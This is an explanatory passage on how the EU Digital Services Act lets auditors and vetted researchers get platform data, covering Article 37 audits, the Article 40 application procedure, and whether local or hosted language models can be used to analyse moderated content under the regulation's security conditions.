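The main European law on such audits is the *Digital Services Act* (European Parliament and Council, 2022), whose strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. *Researcher Access to Platform Data* explains that the audit covers the company's assessment of the risks its service creates and its measures against them. Article 37 doesn't set a maximum error rate for moderation. The audit also differs from one by outsiders because the company hires the auditor.

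*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways that outside researchers can get data under Article 40. One way is to ask a platform directly for data that is already public, which researchers can do if they meet certain criteria. Non-profit organisations can also use this route, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act data access under Digital Services Act*. It helps an auditor look for violations that a platform left up, but not for wrongful removals, because removed posts are no longer public.

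For other data, researchers need approval from a national regulator. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure, which took effect in October 2025. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. They must also explain why they need the data and how they will protect it. The regulator normally has 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a request.

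Researchers can request archives of moderated content, information about moderation algorithms and logs of changes to them. With these, an auditor could look for wrongful removals and check whether a shift in decisions coincided with an update. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Data Access for Researchers under the Data Services Act* points out that applicants must request specific data without knowing what a platform collects, which may be the hard part. The rules also cover only the largest platforms and search engines, so companies that only sell moderation tools do not have to give researchers access. Hartmann and colleagues note in their 2025 audit that this duty applies to Google but not to its subsidiary Jigsaw.

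The regulation's security conditions make a local model easier to use than a hosted one, though researchers aren't required to process data locally. Sending posts to a hosted model gives another company a copy, and researchers would have to address that risk in their application. If personal data leave the EU, the researchers and the platform also need a legal basis for the transfer. A hosted service with European servers and a suitable contract might meet these conditions.

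For sensitive data, the regulator can require a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system run by the platform or a third party. Researchers may have to work there without receiving a copy of the data, which would probably prevent them from sending posts to an outside service. They could run a downloaded model inside the environment if the operator let them bring in the file. The regulation requires enough computing power for the project and forbids platforms to restrict standard analytical tools unless the regulator's request allows it. It doesn't specify whether a language model counts as a standard tool, so it would help to name the model and the graphics card it needs in the application.
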